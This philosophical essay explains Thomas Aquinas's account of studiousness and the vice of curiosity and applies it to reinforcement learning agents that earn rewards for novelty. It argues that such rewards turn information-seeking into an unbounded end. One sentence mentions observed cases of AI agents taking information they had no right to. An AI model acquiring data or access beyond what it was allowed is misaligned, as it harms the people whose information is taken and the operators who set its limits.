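# Studiousness and the vice of curiosity: Aquinas on the desire to know, applied to information-seeking AI

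## The desire to know in Aquinas and in AI: the terms needed

Studiousness (*studiositas* in Latin) is a virtue in the moral theory of Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century friar and theologian who wrote the *Summa Theologiae*. It consists in desiring and pursuing knowledge as reason requires, neither too much nor too little. Aquinas contrasted it with the vice of curiosity (*curiositas*), a badly ordered desire for knowledge. He thought that knowledge is good in itself but that people can desire it in the wrong way.

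Aquinas had a theory of when someone should stop seeking knowledge, and of when they should not have started. It may have a new use, because engineers now build machines that seek information. Some of these machines earn a reward for finding out almost anything new. Others look things up because it helps with a task, such as repairing a program. If a machine always gains from one more fact, its goal sets no point at which it has enough information, though it may still stop because time runs out or a person switches it off. Whether the theory fits machines depends on what its terms mean, and several of them don't mean what a modern reader would expect.

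### Appetite, habit, virtue and temperance

Aquinas uses "appetite" for any power of wanting, including hunger. In *The Summa Theologica* (English edition of 1947), he starts from the claim that everything has some inclination that follows from what it is. In medieval physics, for example, fire tends to rise. He calls this natural appetite, and it needs no awareness. Animals and people can also take in what other things are like and then want them. Sensitive appetite follows what the senses perceive, as when a lion sees a stag. Intellectual appetite, which is the will, follows what the intellect understands. It can have a general object, as when a person hates every kind of thief, and it can seek goods that no sense perceives, for which Aquinas's examples are knowledge and the virtues.

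Aquinas holds that each power of the soul has a natural pull towards its own object, as sight does towards seeing and hearing towards sounds. A higher appetite moves an animal to want what suits it as a whole. The mind's pull towards truth is therefore distinct from the decision to find something out, which the will makes and can make badly. This is why studiousness governs an appetite and not the intellect. In the part of the *Summa* translated in New Advent's *Question 166. Studiousness*, Aquinas distinguishes judging truly from applying one's mind rightly to a particular matter, so a person can reason without error about something he had no business looking into.

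For Aquinas, a habit is a disposition that does not change easily. Aquinas Online, an introductory site, gives the example of a temperate person, who is settled in desiring only the appropriate amount of food. Such a person does not have to fight off a craving at every meal. A virtue is a good habit that inclines a person to act in accordance with reason. Aquinas counts four principal or "cardinal" virtues, which are prudence (which perfects practical reasoning), justice, fortitude and temperance.

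Temperance restrains the desires most likely to pull a person away from reason. In *Of Temperance*, the question of the *Summa* on this virtue, Aquinas ties it in the strict sense to food, drink and sex. He makes studiousness a lesser virtue attached to it, since people also desire knowledge by nature and can desire it immoderately. Reichberg, in *Studiositas, The Virtue of Attention*, points out that Aristotle had expressly excluded the pleasures of learning from temperance, and that Aquinas included them under the influence of Augustine. Aquinas grants in *Of Temperance* that pleasures of the mind already accord with reason and so need no control, except where one of them gets in the way of another that is greater and more binding. This exception means that a person can do wrong even by reading a good book.

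Aquinas holds that the end, or purpose, a thing serves determines how much of it is enough. Food serves life and health, so the needs of life determine how much a temperate person eats. These needs go beyond survival to include living decently and according to one's station, and a temperate person may also enjoy harmless extras in moderation.

Following Aristotle, Aquinas draws a consequence from this rule: desire for a means is limited, because the end fixes how much of it is useful, while desire for an end is not. Someone who wants money to live on wants a finite amount, but someone who makes riches the purpose of life can always want more. Reichberg likewise compares the intemperate inquirer, who looks for complete satisfaction in the endless variety of natural things, to the miser, who looks for it in possessions.

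### Two senses of "curiosity"

In ordinary English, curiosity is a strong desire to know or learn, and most people think well of it. One writer in the Catholic Review had counted it as a strength and learned only after forty years as a Catholic that it was officially a vice. The writer explains that the vice is pursuing knowledge poorly, through a bad motive, method or content. The Latin *curiositas*, from *cura* (care), could have either sense. *Studiositas and Curiositas* (Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz, 2022) distinguishes curiosity as care and attention, which is a natural tendency, from the vice, which is that tendency in disorder. The curiosity a schoolteacher praises is usually what Aquinas calls the natural desire to know. The disagreement between Aquinas and Stewart-Rozema (2019), who defends curiosity as a virtue in *Careful Curiosity*, is therefore smaller than the words suggest,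 though some disagreement may remain.

The Latin *studium* is broader than the English word "study". Reichberg explains that it covers any vigorous and purposeful application of the mind, including manual work that takes concentration. Studiousness is therefore a virtue for anyone who chooses what to attend to, not only for scholars.

Researchers who build curious machines use "curiosity" in its modern sense. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (Ady, Shariff and colleagues, 2022) surveys both the psychology and the engineering. It concentrates on *specific* curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information, which psychologists distinguish from the search for stimulation that relieves boredom. Two of the five properties bear on when curiosity stops. "Cessation when satisfied" means that the desire for an answer ends once a person has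 it, and "voluntary exposure" means that people look for situations that will make them curious again. The paper gives the example of a reader who finishes a mystery, perhaps at the expense of sleep, and goes straight back to the bookshop for another. This reader keeps reading even though each story answers the questions it raises. Aquinas's theory concerns the decision to seek out another mystery, and whether the reader ought to do so at that time.

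### Agents, rewards and beliefs

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a machine learns from the results of its own actions. Ady and colleagues explain its terms using the same bookshop example. An *agent* is a program, or a robot running one, that observes its surroundings and acts on them step by step. The effect of an action depends on the situation. For example, a step forward takes a customer into the shop only if the door is open. Along with its observations, the agent receives a *reward*, which is a number. Its task is to collect as much reward as it can over time, though later reward usually counts for less. Its *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action in each situation.

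An agent can learn by keeping an estimate of the *value* of each situation, meaning how much reward it can expect from there onwards. It acts, receives some reward and lands in a new situation. It then compares its old estimate with the reward it got plus the estimated value of the new situation, and moves the old estimate a small step towards that sum. Over many repetitions, actions that lead to reward become more frequent, without anyone having to show the agent the right move.

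An agent must balance trying new actions, which may turn out better, against using what it has already learned. Engineers call this the dilemma of exploration and exploitation. It is hardest where reward is rare, as in a video game with many rooms to cross before the first points. One remedy is a *curiosity reward*, a signal for novelty, surprise or learning. Designers have based it on how badly the agent predicted what it saw, on how fast its predictions improve, or on information gain, which is how much an observation changes its beliefs. They either add this signal to the reward for the task or use it alone. When the signal depends on surprise, it fades as a thing becomes predictable, so the agent moves on to the next one, behaving more like the reader in the bookshop than like a studious person.

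*Belief* here means a set of probabilities. Suppose a robot needs its charger, which is in one of two closed cupboards, and gives each cupboard an even chance of holding it. Opening one cupboard changes one probability to 1 and the other to 0. The robot learns nothing about where the charger is from an observation that changes none of the probabilities.

The cupboards also illustrate the difference between a *final goal*, which an agent wants for itself, and a *means*, which it wants only for what it brings about. The robot that needs power opens a cupboard as a means, so once it finds the charger it has no reason to open the second one. If its only reward were for new information, looking inside would be the final goal, and the second cupboard would be as good a target as the first. A robot with both kinds of reward is a mixed case. Aquinas notes in *Of Temperance* that the purpose of work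 can differ from the worker's purpose. For example, building aims at a house, while the builder may want profit. Curiosity rewards often have this structure. The designer adds one as a means to better performance on the task, but the agent's total reward counts each point for novelty whether or not it helps with the task. The agent therefore treats novelty as an end, and by Aquinas's rule its pursuit of novelty no longer has a natural limit.

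Words such as "want" and "appetite", when applied to a machine, can describe how it behaves, what it works towards and how it adjusts when blocked, without implying that it feels anything. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, use the word "moral" in this functional way and leave aside whether a machine could be truly moral. Many followers of Aquinas would object to going much further. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, finds it highly unlikely that anyone will design an AI with properly human virtues. He allows that more limited systems might be virtuous in some sense, but questions whether categories made for human dispositions should apply to artefacts at all. The functional sense is enough for asking whether a machine's search for information follows the pattern that Aquinas called disordered, but not for blaming the machine.

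### Earlier writing on the subject

The paper closest in subject is Loria (2025), in *Contemplación vs. producción*, which discusses studiousness, contemplation and AI together. Loria divides human life into contemplation, action and production, and argues, with the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, that a culture of work and consumption has lost the leisure that studiousness requires. Loria grants that AI helps with production and may help people think through moral decisions, although they remain responsible for what they decide. Contemplation is different because the effort of understanding is part of its value. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay has the result but has skipped the effort that would have changed him. This is a good argument about people who use AI, but Loria does not consider AI itself as a seeker of knowledge.

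Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz apply the concepts of studiousness and curiosity to academic research. They describe five common disorders of university life as forms of the vice of curiosity and offer studiousness as the remedy. They write about universities under pressure to quantify all work, including the search for knowledge. Although they do not compare this to reinforcement learning, a researcher judged by number of publications is somewhat like an agent with a numerical reward.

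In *How Our Intellectual Appetites Make Us Vulnerable to Existential Risks*, Ruddell makes the boldest claim, that a possessive appetite for knowledge generates today's existential risks, meaning dangers to humanity's survival or its whole future. Ruddell relies on the theologian Paul Griffiths, for whom the studious person seeks knowledge as a participant in a world received as a gift, while the curious person seeks to own and master it. The essay offers no evidence that this appetite, rather than, say, commercial or military competition, produces the risks. It, too, concerns human knowers.

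Other recent writing in the tradition of Aquinas also treats AI mainly as something for people to use well or badly. *Would Aquinas and Zhu Xi Embrace AI?* (2025) draws on Aquinas and the twelfth-century Chinese philosopher Zhu Xi for advice on responsible use. The Pontifical University of St. Thomas Aquinas in Rome held a conference called "Artificial Intelligence: A Tool for Virtue?", which the Catholic Review covered.

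*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) notes several proposals to model artificial moral agents on virtue ethics, the branch of ethics that starts from character. It says one reason the idea has eluded programmers is that the theory presupposes a rich picture of human emotion, reasoning and culture, which nobody knows how to compute. Berberich and Diepold come closest to the present question. They take Aristotle's remark that an irrational being's desire for pleasure is insatiable and apply it to agents that maximise reward. They argue that a temperate machine would not desire limitless self-improvement, and would not want to remove its own temperance, because that virtue would be part of its character rather than an external constraint. This distinction is useful, but their argument depends on training being able to produce such a character, and they concede that the major challenge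 is specifying a reward for living well rather than for pleasure. They discuss temperance, prudence, justice, courage, gentleness and friendship, but not studiousness.

Searches of the web and preprints found no work that applies studiousness and the vice of curiosity to reinforcement learning. The application made here is therefore new and has not yet received the criticism that an established position would have.

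Four kinds of evidence bear on this subject. Aquinas's text and the arguments over it can show what he held and whether his reasons are good, but not how any machine behaves. Mathematical proofs can establish what an agent would do if it met certain assumptions exactly, which real systems seldom do. Experiments show what particular systems did under known conditions, and can identify a cause by changing one condition at a time, but their results may not hold for other systems or settings. Observed cases in which AI agents, or the companies that make them, took information they had no right to show what happens outside the laboratory. The causes of these cases are harder to establish, and much of the record comes from the companies themselves.

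## Studiousness: how Aquinas says the desire to know should be governed

Aquinas discusses studiousness in one short question of the *Summa*, which has two articles. In each article, he poses a yes-or-no question, raises several objections to the answer he will give, cites an authority who supports his answer, argues for it, and replies to the objections one by one. Two of his best ideas about studiousness appear in these replies, so anyone who reads only his main arguments will miss much of the theory.

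### What studiousness is about

Aquinas argues that studiousness is primarily about knowledge, even though people can study to do almost anything well. In New Advent's translation, he defines study as "keen application of the mind to something". He argues that nobody can apply the mind to a thing except by knowing it, so the mind turns to knowledge first, and only afterwards to whatever the knowledge helps a person do. He also holds that each virtue belongs to the matter it concerns first and foremost. Fortitude, for example, is about the danger of death, even though a brave person may also bear lesser pains well. Studiousness therefore belongs to knowledge, and it extends to work such as carpentry because a carpenter has to know how wood behaves to get a joint right.

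Two other objections are that people can be curious about fine clothes and that, according to the prophet Jeremiah, everyone studies covetousness. Aquinas replies that people's minds go where their affections are. Most people are fond of bodily comfort, so they want to find out how best to provide for it. A covetous man craves gain, and he needs skill in worldly business to get much of it. In both examples, a desire for something else produces a desire to know. Aquinas still counts what the covetous man does as study, even though the man may not care about truth for its own sake.

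### Why it is a moral virtue

In the second article, Aquinas argues by analogy that studiousness is a part of temperance. The body naturally desires food and sex, and the soul naturally desires to know, as Aristotle observes at the start of his *Metaphysics*, so the desire to know needs moderating too. Aquinas calls studiousness a "potential part" of temperance, his term for a lesser virtue attached to a principal one.

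Aquinas also places studiousness under modesty. In the part of the *Summa* on modesty that the Thomistic Institute reproduces, he explains that temperance in the strict sense deals only with pleasures of touch, because they are especially difficult to restrain. Modesty covers more ordinary matters and includes both studiousness and humility, which moderates the mind's movement towards some excellence.

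Aquinas himself raises a weak point in the analogy as an objection. People crave food and sex, but knowledge is a condition of the intellect, which is perfected by a separate class of intellectual virtues, such as science and wisdom. Since a moral virtue perfects an appetite, it isn't obvious why one should have anything to do with knowledge.

Aquinas replies that knowing involves two goods, judging truly and applying the mind rightly. The intellectual virtues secure the first, which he calls having "a true estimate about each thing". Studiousness secures the second, which is a moral good because appetite applies the mind "in this or that way to this or that thing". An astronomer who calculates an orbit correctly while her child waits to be picked up from school has the intellectual good but lacks the moral one.

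Aquinas gives the reason for this division in an earlier part of the *Summa*, CCEL's *Whether the habits of the speculative intellect are virtues*. A habit can make someone able to do a good thing, and it can also incline them to use that ability well. Science does only the first. A geometer can consider truths of geometry, but whether he does so at a given moment depends on his will. Aquinas says that a virtue of the will, such as charity or justice, has to supply the right use. He doesn't mention studiousness there, but it fits the description. So someone could become far more intelligent without becoming more studious, because intelligence increases what a person can find out but doesn't determine what they choose to look into.

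Another objection is that studiousness might seem to be just another name for virtue in general, since Aristotle often calls every good person *spoudaios*, which the Latin translators rendered as "studious". Aquinas answers that every moral virtue needs prudence to complete it, and prudence is a kind of knowledge, so the name extends to all the virtues even though studiousness in the proper sense is about knowledge.

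### Restraint and effort

The last and best objection in the question is that temperance takes its name from holding back, while "study" means applying oneself. If studiousness is about effort, its opposite should be laziness rather than too much curiosity. Isidore of Seville, an early medieval bishop who compiled an encyclopaedia, had even defined a studious man as one who is "curious to study".

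Aquinas starts from Aristotle's advice that people should guard most against whatever nature most inclines them to. Nature inclines people to fear death and to seek bodily pleasure, so fortitude mostly consists in standing firm and temperance in restraint. With knowledge, people have two opposed natural inclinations. Because of their soul they want to know things, and because of their body they want to avoid the trouble of learning them. A student who spends the evening clicking through articles about shipwrecks instead of opening a statistics textbook may be giving in to both. Studiousness therefore restrains the desire to know and also supplies the keenness to go on when learning is tiresome.

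Aquinas considers restraint more essential to studiousness than effort, although the virtue takes its name from the effort. Studiousness is about knowledge, which the desire to know seeks directly. The trouble of learning is only an obstacle to knowledge, so studiousness deals with it indirectly, by removing it. This argument concerns how to define the virtue and doesn't show that too much inquiry is more common than too little. A teacher whose pupils avoid studying could accept it and still spend every lesson urging them to study.

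Aquinas calls restraint more essential to studiousness than effort, even though people need effort to learn. He seems to mean that the need for restraint would remain even if the need for effort disappeared. Someone who could learn without any trouble would not need the keenness that overcomes trouble, but could still look into the wrong things, or into good things at the wrong time.

Reichberg emphasizes the effort more than Aquinas does, and describes it as intellectual courage. On this reading, the studious person withstands fatigue, distracting pleasures, and pressure to agree with prevailing opinion. In this question Aquinas speaks only of the trouble of learning, though Reichberg points out that elsewhere he allows for martyrs who die for a truth about the natural world and not only for the faith. Reichberg also remarks that Aquinas never names the vice of making too little effort,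 which Reichberg calls intellectual indolence. Aquinas does use the phrase "neglect of study" in the objection about effort, but he doesn't discuss it further, while he devotes the whole of the next question to the vice of curiosity.

### Studiousness as attention

Reichberg's main proposal is that studiousness is the virtue of attention. He bases this on Aquinas's definition of *studium* as *vehemens applicatio mentis ad aliquid*, the vehement application of the mind to something. For Aquinas, "application" means the voluntary use of a power, and "mind" here includes the senses and the imagination as well as the intellect. Watching a bird closely is therefore *studium* just as much as following a proof is. On this account, a person has the virtue when he attends to what deserves his attention.

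This reading explains how a single virtue can both hold a person back and drive him on. People have limited attention, so giving it to one thing means withholding it from others. When the student finally stops reading about shipwrecks and turns to his statistics, he exercises restraint and effort in a single act.

Reichberg traces the idea back to Plato. At the end of the first book of the *Republic*, Socrates scolds himself for behaving like a glutton who snatches at each dish before he has enjoyed the last one. He had started by asking what justice is, but moved on to other questions before answering it, and as a result he now knows nothing. His fault was in how he moved from one question to the next, not in how much he asked.

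Attention can't explain every fault in the desire to know. A student who works hard at chemistry in order to poison someone is paying excellent attention to the subject, but his purpose is bad, and Aquinas includes bad purposes among the faults of this desire. The word "attention" also shifts the emphasis away from wanting, which Aquinas stressed.

Reichberg recommends reading Aquinas together with the twentieth-century French philosopher Simone Weil, who thought that the real object of school studies is to develop the power of attention. Weil held that will-power has almost no place in study, because only desire can lead the intelligence, and desire requires joy in the work. Reichberg concludes that teachers should above all convey the joy of knowing truth. This may well help pupils get started, but Reichberg also says that the appetite for knowledge tends to excess because knowing is pleasant,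 so the same joy could make it harder for them to stop. Aquinas would presumably answer that a settled habit can moderate a pleasure without spoiling it.

### Whether the desire to know has a limit

If a virtue moderates the desire for knowledge, some amount of knowledge should be enough. Aquinas's rule that people want ends without limit but only a limited amount of the means suggests when knowledge is enough. He argues for the rule most fully in New Advent's *Question 30. Concupiscence*, where he asks whether concupiscence, the craving for something pleasant, is infinite.

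Aquinas begins by separating two kinds of craving. Some cravings are natural, like those for food and drink. The body needs only a finite amount, so nobody wants an infinite quantity of meat. A person who has eaten will want to eat again, but only because food doesn't last. Other cravings come from reasoning, when people persuade themselves that something beyond their natural needs would be good. These cravings can be unlimited, because reasoning can always go one step further, as in adding numbers. A person who wants riches in this way may want to be as rich as possible.

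Aquinas then offers the difference between ends and means as a second explanation. His example of an end is health: if health is good for its own sake, better health is better still, and so on without limit. He calls a craving infinite when there is always something more to want, though he says that a person thinks of each thing they crave as finite.

It isn't clear that this argument covers knowledge. Earlier in the same question, Aquinas says that concupiscence, properly speaking, is a desire for what pleases the senses, and a modern translation, also headed *Question 30. Concupiscence*, explains the word as "sentient desire". He says people speak of a concupiscence for wisdom either because that desire resembles concupiscence or because the mind's desire can be so intense that it overflows into the lower appetite. He adds that the rule about ends and means holds for any other things a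 person craves, but strictly these would be other pleasures of the senses.

Better support comes from New Advent's *Question 27. The principle act of charity, which is to love*, in a later passage on whether one can love God too much. There Aquinas applies the rule to "all matters of appetite and action", which must include the will and so the desire to know. He says that the end is the measure of everything done for its sake, and that only the things measured can be too big or too small. A physician, for example, makes health as perfect as he can but gives only as much medicine as health demands. Aquinas uses the physician again in CCEL's *Whether, in this life, perfection consists in the observance of the commandments*, where he adds diet to the things to be measured.

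Aquinas says that the desire for means is not infinite, but his premises support a slightly weaker claim, that people have reason to want no more of a means than the end requires. That amount is finite if the end is to feed a household. It is also finite for medicine, because an overdose does harm, whereas one more fact seldom does. If a person's end were to cure every disease, and each new fact brought it a little closer, the suitable amount of knowledge might have no limit, even though the person wanted all of it purely as a means.

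When people want knowledge as an end, Aquinas expects them to go on wanting it. In his other survey of theology, the *Summa contra Gentiles*, in a chapter titled *That man's ultimate happiness is not in this life* (aquinas.cc's English translation), he argues that a person who had reached complete happiness would desire nothing more. But the more people understand, the more they want to understand, and this would stop only for someone who understood everything, which no mere human being ever has. He adds that each generation makes discoveries beyond those of the one before, so humanity is always still on its way to knowing the truth. He also argues that the human intellect can know the forms of all things, meaning what makes each kind of thing what it is, and that it remains incomplete until it knows them all, or at least those of material things.

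Unlike hunger, which returns because food runs out, the desire to understand more comes from having understood something already. Two chapters later, in a passage that Reichberg quotes, Aquinas says that no other desire carries people as high as the desire to understand the truth, and that those who look for happiness in lesser things should be ashamed. He clearly doesn't think that governing this desire means having less of it.

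Aquinas believed that the desire to know must be possible to satisfy, because nature does nothing in vain and an unsatisfiable natural desire would be in vain. He concluded that it is satisfied after death, in the knowledge of God. He also held that the intellect naturally desires to know the kinds and natures of things, not every particular object or other people's thoughts. So although the desire never ends in this life, it is not a desire for an endless supply of facts. For a reader who rejects the premise about nature or the belief in an afterlife, the desire has no end.

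Aquinas thus holds both that people should moderate the desire to know and that no amount of knowledge they can have in this life will satisfy it. These claims would conflict if studiousness limited how much people should know. Aquinas was aware of the difficulty. The next question of the *Summa* (in Latin and English at aquinas.cc) opens with objections that knowledge is good in its essence, that there cannot be too much of such a good, and that nobody sins by desiring what is good. These objections would be hard to answer if studiousness set such a limit.

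Studiousness is better read as a check on the order of inquiry, not its quantity. The words about applying the mind in this or that way, to this or that thing, don't specify how much a person should know. Even with food and drink, no single amount is temperate for everyone in every circumstance, and a temperate man need not weigh out his food in ounces, according to the Catholic Treasury Network's summary of Aquinas. Aquinas's warning against seeking knowledge "immoderately" can be read in light of the physician example, where a dose is immoderate if it doesn't fit the patient's health, whether it is too large or too small.

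This is an interpretation, since Aquinas never explicitly says "order, not quantity." He does speak of restraint, and a person who puts inquiries in order will often drop some of them. *How Study Can Be Virtuous*, an article in a Dominican journal written soon after the liners *Stockholm* and *Andrea Doria* collided in 1956, supports a similar reading. It complains that such events can hold the attention of half the world for days. It calls the desire for knowledge boundless and says that studiousness should bring it into harmony with the other necessities of life, which is different from reducing it.

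### A physician deciding how much to read

*Medical Practice in the Thought of Thomas Aquinas* (2007) derives a principle of medical ethics from the passages about the physician. A doctor may wish for a patient's recovery without limit but must limit the means used to achieve it, and so shouldn't simply choose the strongest drug. Reading is also one of the doctor's means, so the same rule should apply to it.

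Suppose a woman comes into hospital with a serious infection and needs an antibiotic within the hour. Two drugs would work, but the better one for most people is dangerous for anyone with weak kidneys, and her physician doesn't know how well hers work. He ought to look up her blood test, because it takes five minutes and the result may change what he prescribes. (Decision theorists would say the result has a high value of information.) While looking, he comes across a good, long article on how chemists discovered one of the drugs. Nothing in it could affect which drug she gets or how much, so if he stops to read it, he resembles the physician who gives more medicine than health demands.

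There is nothing wrong with the article. He might read it at home that evening, with his patients in a colleague's care, without harming anyone. A researcher developing new antibiotics might have to read it along with two hundred others, and reading more would not make her less temperate than he is. The cases differ in the purpose of the reading and in what the reader owes other people at the time.

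He can also read too little. At the end of a night shift he may feel fairly sure about her kidneys and not want to bother opening the results. This is the bodily reluctance Aquinas describes, and here studiousness requires him to make the effort. A physician who keeps reading because he is afraid to decide is harder to judge. He looks conscientious, and everything he reads may concern her infection. But he now wants to be certain, which is more than he needs to treat her, and by the rule about ends there will always be something more he could check.

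A critic could object that this is common sense, and that Aquinas gives the physician no way to work out when to stop. Reichberg concedes that Aquinas is not very specific about who should seek what knowledge, when or where. Aquinas thought that moral science can't settle particular cases and left them to prudence. His account does rule some things out, such as reading for pleasure while a patient waits for treatment. It helps less when the physician has to choose between two good uses of his time. Suppose the woman is now stable but frightened, and he has a free hour. He could sit with her or read about a new treatment that might save someone next year. Aquinas would have him ask which end is greater and which is more binding, and here the greater end may not be the more binding one.

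## Curiosity: the ways in which Aquinas says the desire to know goes wrong

Aquinas is more specific about bad uses of the mind than about how to choose between good ones. In the question of the *Summa* that follows the one on studiousness, he lists the ways a person can want knowledge wrongly. One article covers knowledge that people gain by study and reasoning, and the other covers what they take in through the senses. He gives most of the faults no more than a sentence and a quotation, so how we interpret them depends a good deal on whom he quotes and how much of the quotation he accepts.

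### Good knowledge and bad desire

The whole list rests on Aquinas's claim, in New Advent's *Question 167. Curiosity*, that people must judge the knowledge of truth differently from the desire and effort to get it. Knowledge of truth is good "strictly speaking" and can be bad only "accidentally", because of something that comes of it. He names two such results, taking pride in the knowledge and using it to sin. Aquinas.cc's *Question 167 Curiosity*, which prints the Latin beside the English, gives the two terms as *per se* and *per accidens*. "Accidentally" here means that the badness belongs to something joined to the knowledge, not that it is unintentional. If a locksmith burgles a house, the burglary is bad, but his understanding of locks is still good.

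The desire to know can itself be right or wrong. Suppose two people take the same course in locksmithing, one to earn a living and the other to become a burglar. They learn the same things, but the would-be burglar's study is bad from the first day, even if she never commits a burglary. An honest locksmith who falls into debt years later and robs a customer misuses what he knows, but his desire to learn it was not wrong.

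Aquinas considers three objections to this. One is that, as Aristotle says, there cannot be too much of an essential good, and knowledge seems to be such a good because it completes the mind. Aquinas replies that the highest human good is perfect knowledge of the highest truth, not knowledge of any truth. The desire to know a lesser truth can therefore go wrong by not leading towards the highest one. This reply will persuade only someone who already agrees that one truth ranks above all others and that inquiry ought to lead to it.

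Aquinas's reply to the next objection relies on fewer assumptions, and an atheist could accept it. The objection is that all knowledge comes from God and makes people resemble God, so wanting any amount of it cannot be a sin. Aquinas answers that a person can still misuse knowledge or want it in a disordered way, "since even the desire for good should be regulated in due manner". For example, a father's love for his daughter is good, but he can still go wrong by spending everything on her and nothing on her brother.

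The last objection is about philosophy, which in Aquinas's time included the study of nature. The objector argues that if the vice of curiosity could concern the intellect, it would surely concern philosophy, yet studying philosophy does not seem sinful. In the Bible, Daniel and his companions refused the king of Babylon's meat and wine for fear of defilement but agreed to learn Babylonian wisdom. Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, concluded that they saw no sin in learning it. Augustine had told Christians to claim whatever truths the philosophers had stated, as if from unjust owners. Aquinas largely agrees. He calls the study of philosophy "lawful and commendable" because the philosophers had grasped truths that God revealed to them, and he complains only of certain philosophers who misuse truth to attack the faith.

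Aquinas also quotes an opposing view from Jerome, who wrote that a man who wrestles day and night with logic, or a student of nature who gazes into the heavens, walks in darkness of mind. Aquinas infers only that curiosity about such sciences *may* be sinful, a much milder claim than Jerome's.

### Five ways to want knowledge wrongly

Aquinas says the desire to know can go wrong when people want knowledge for the sake of the evil attached to it. Some people study in order to take pride in what they know. Aquinas quotes Augustine on those who keenly explore the physical world while ignorant of God, and grow so proud that one would think they lived in the heavens they argue about. Others study in order to do wrong, like the people in the book of Jeremiah who taught their tongues to speak lies.

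In this passage Aquinas doesn't say why pride in knowledge should worry anyone except the proud person. Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz offer a reason from university life. A researcher who wants praise and invitations above all will keep quiet about true ideas that his circle dislikes, and will gradually go along with false ones. If that is right, pride also harms the inquiry itself.

The other four faults can occur even when the knowledge does no harm, because Aquinas places the disorder in the desire and effort to know. Neglected duty is the easiest to recognise. Jerome complained of priests who put aside the gospels and the prophets to read stage plays and sing the love songs of pastoral poems. Aquinas faults them for letting a less useful study draw them away from one they were obliged to do. The fault requires both the less useful study and the neglected duty, so a priest who has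 prepared his sermon may read a comedy without committing it.

Reichberg cites a different example from an earlier work by Aquinas, a commentary on the standard theology textbook of the Middle Ages. A judge becomes so absorbed in geometry that he fails to deal with his cases. His study interferes with the duties of his office rather than with another course of study, so the example makes the fault broader and closer to ordinary life.

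The desire to know can go wrong when it draws someone away from a duty, as with the father in an essay for Mere Orthodoxy who came to see that reading theology can be the most selfish thing he does when there is a diaper to change. In the *Summa*, Aquinas mentions only the neglect of another study. But he uses "study" broadly enough to include practical work, so he may have meant to include such duties.

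For Aquinas, pursuing a less useful study is wrong when it keeps people from work they are obliged to do, not merely because the study is useless. Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz apply this fault to humanities scholars who think pressing social problems are not scholarly enough for them. The charge holds only if those scholars have a duty to society to work on those problems, which some, such as a historian of medieval coinage, might well dispute.

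Aquinas's example of learning from a forbidden source is asking demons about the future. He calls this "superstitious curiosity", and quotes Augustine's suggestion that it may have kept the philosophers from the faith. He doesn't say here that the demons answer falsely, so the wrong seems to lie in asking them at all. The Latin phrase for such a source, *ab eo a quo non licet*, can mean either someone or something, so it could also cover another person's diary, though Aquinas mentions only demons.

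As a modern case, Reichberg asks whether later scientists should have access to data that Nazi scientists obtained by cruel experiments on people. He leaves the question open. The case differs from Aquinas's example of consulting a demon, where the consulting is itself wrong, because a doctor who reads the data today takes no part in the experiments. Reichberg adds that Aquinas thought it a mark of pride to refuse instruction from others, and that he recognised docility, the readiness to learn from a teacher or a tradition, as a virtue. Aquinas is therefore not recommending a general suspicion of sources.

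The desire to know also goes wrong when a person wants to know the truth about creatures, meaning anything God has made, without referring that knowledge to its due end, the knowledge of God. Aquinas again relies on Augustine, who wrote that people should study creatures as a step towards immortal things and not out of "empty and perishable curiosity". Reichberg warns against reading this as a condemnation of natural science, since Aquinas spends several chapters of the *Summa contra Gentiles* explaining why the study of creatures is praiseworthy. The fault lies in the will rather than in a mistake about theology, as when an entomologist looks to beetles for the complete satisfaction that only God could give her. Aquinas doesn't say how often she would have to think of God, or whether dedicating her work to God once would be enough.

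This is by far the broadest of the faults. An entomologist who doesn't believe in God may do her duty, learn from honest sources, know her limits and wish everyone well, and Aquinas would still say her inquiry lacked its proper end. Whether his theory needs this fault is a separate question.

Aquinas also warns against overreach, or studying what is above one's own intelligence, because it easily leads to error. He quotes the book of Sirach, "Seek not the things that are too high for thee", but gives no example. Whether a study is overreach depends on the inquirer's ability, so a proof that is too hard for one student may be routine for another. He can't have meant to forbid lofty subjects altogether, since he spent much of his life writing about God. Reichberg links overreach to pride, because proud people also hope for goods beyond their strength. Gómez Rodas and Castellanos-Muñoz find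 the fault in academics who publish on a striking number of topics without studying any of them in depth, and in those who take on projects beyond their ability to obtain funding.

One difficulty with Aquinas's reason is that everyone who learns something hard begins above their ability and makes mistakes. A medical student will probably misread her first heart tracing. If a cardiologist is beside her, she finds out what she got wrong, but if she is alone and treats the patient based on her reading, she may do serious harm. It would make sense to call inquiry above one's ability a fault only when nobody is likely to catch the error, but Aquinas doesn't limit it this way.

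### Looking at things and looking at people

In the second article, Aquinas says that the senses serve two purposes. They help people and other animals find what they need and avoid what would hurt them, and in people they also supply material for understanding. Someone who uses the senses in an orderly way for either purpose is studious. A person can go wrong by looking at something useless that distracts from a useful thought, or by looking at something for a harmful purpose.

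Aquinas's example of idle looking comes from Augustine, who confessed that he no longer went to the circus to watch a dog chase a hare, but that if he happened to pass such a chase in the country, it might distract him from some weighty thought. This standard is stricter than the one for neglected duty, because Jerome's priests were obliged to read the gospels, while Augustine presumably had no duty to keep thinking his weighty thought. The difference may come from Aquinas's view that sense knowledge serves a further purpose, whereas understanding a truth is good in itself. Even so, he can hardly have considered every glance at a running dog a sin, since he allows a temperate person harmless pleasures.

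Aquinas gives two examples of looking that serves harm. A man looks at a woman to lust after her, and people pry into what others do to disparage them. An objector points out that wrongful pleasures of touch and taste already have names, lust and gluttony, and asks why sight should be any different. Aquinas answers that the glutton enjoys using the food, while the curious person enjoys the knowledge, which can come through any of the senses. On this account, a man who orders fermented shark only to find out what it tastes like is curious, not gluttonous.

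Aquinas praises some kinds of inquiry into other people's affairs. One is watching our neighbours for our own good, so that their good deeds encourage us to do better. Another is watching a neighbour for his good, in order to correct him if he does wrong, but we must do this "according to the rule of charity and the duty of one's position". A head teacher who sits at the back of a new colleague's lesson to help him improve meets both requirements. A parent who slips in for the same reason may be just as kind, but her position doesn't give her that duty.

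Watching becomes sinful when people look for a neighbour's faults in order to despise him, speak ill of him, or merely disturb him. The Latin for the last, *inutiliter inquietandum*, means disturbing to no useful purpose, so Aquinas seems to allow that some disturbance is useful, as when an inspector visits a restaurant kitchen unannounced.

### What Aquinas took from Augustine

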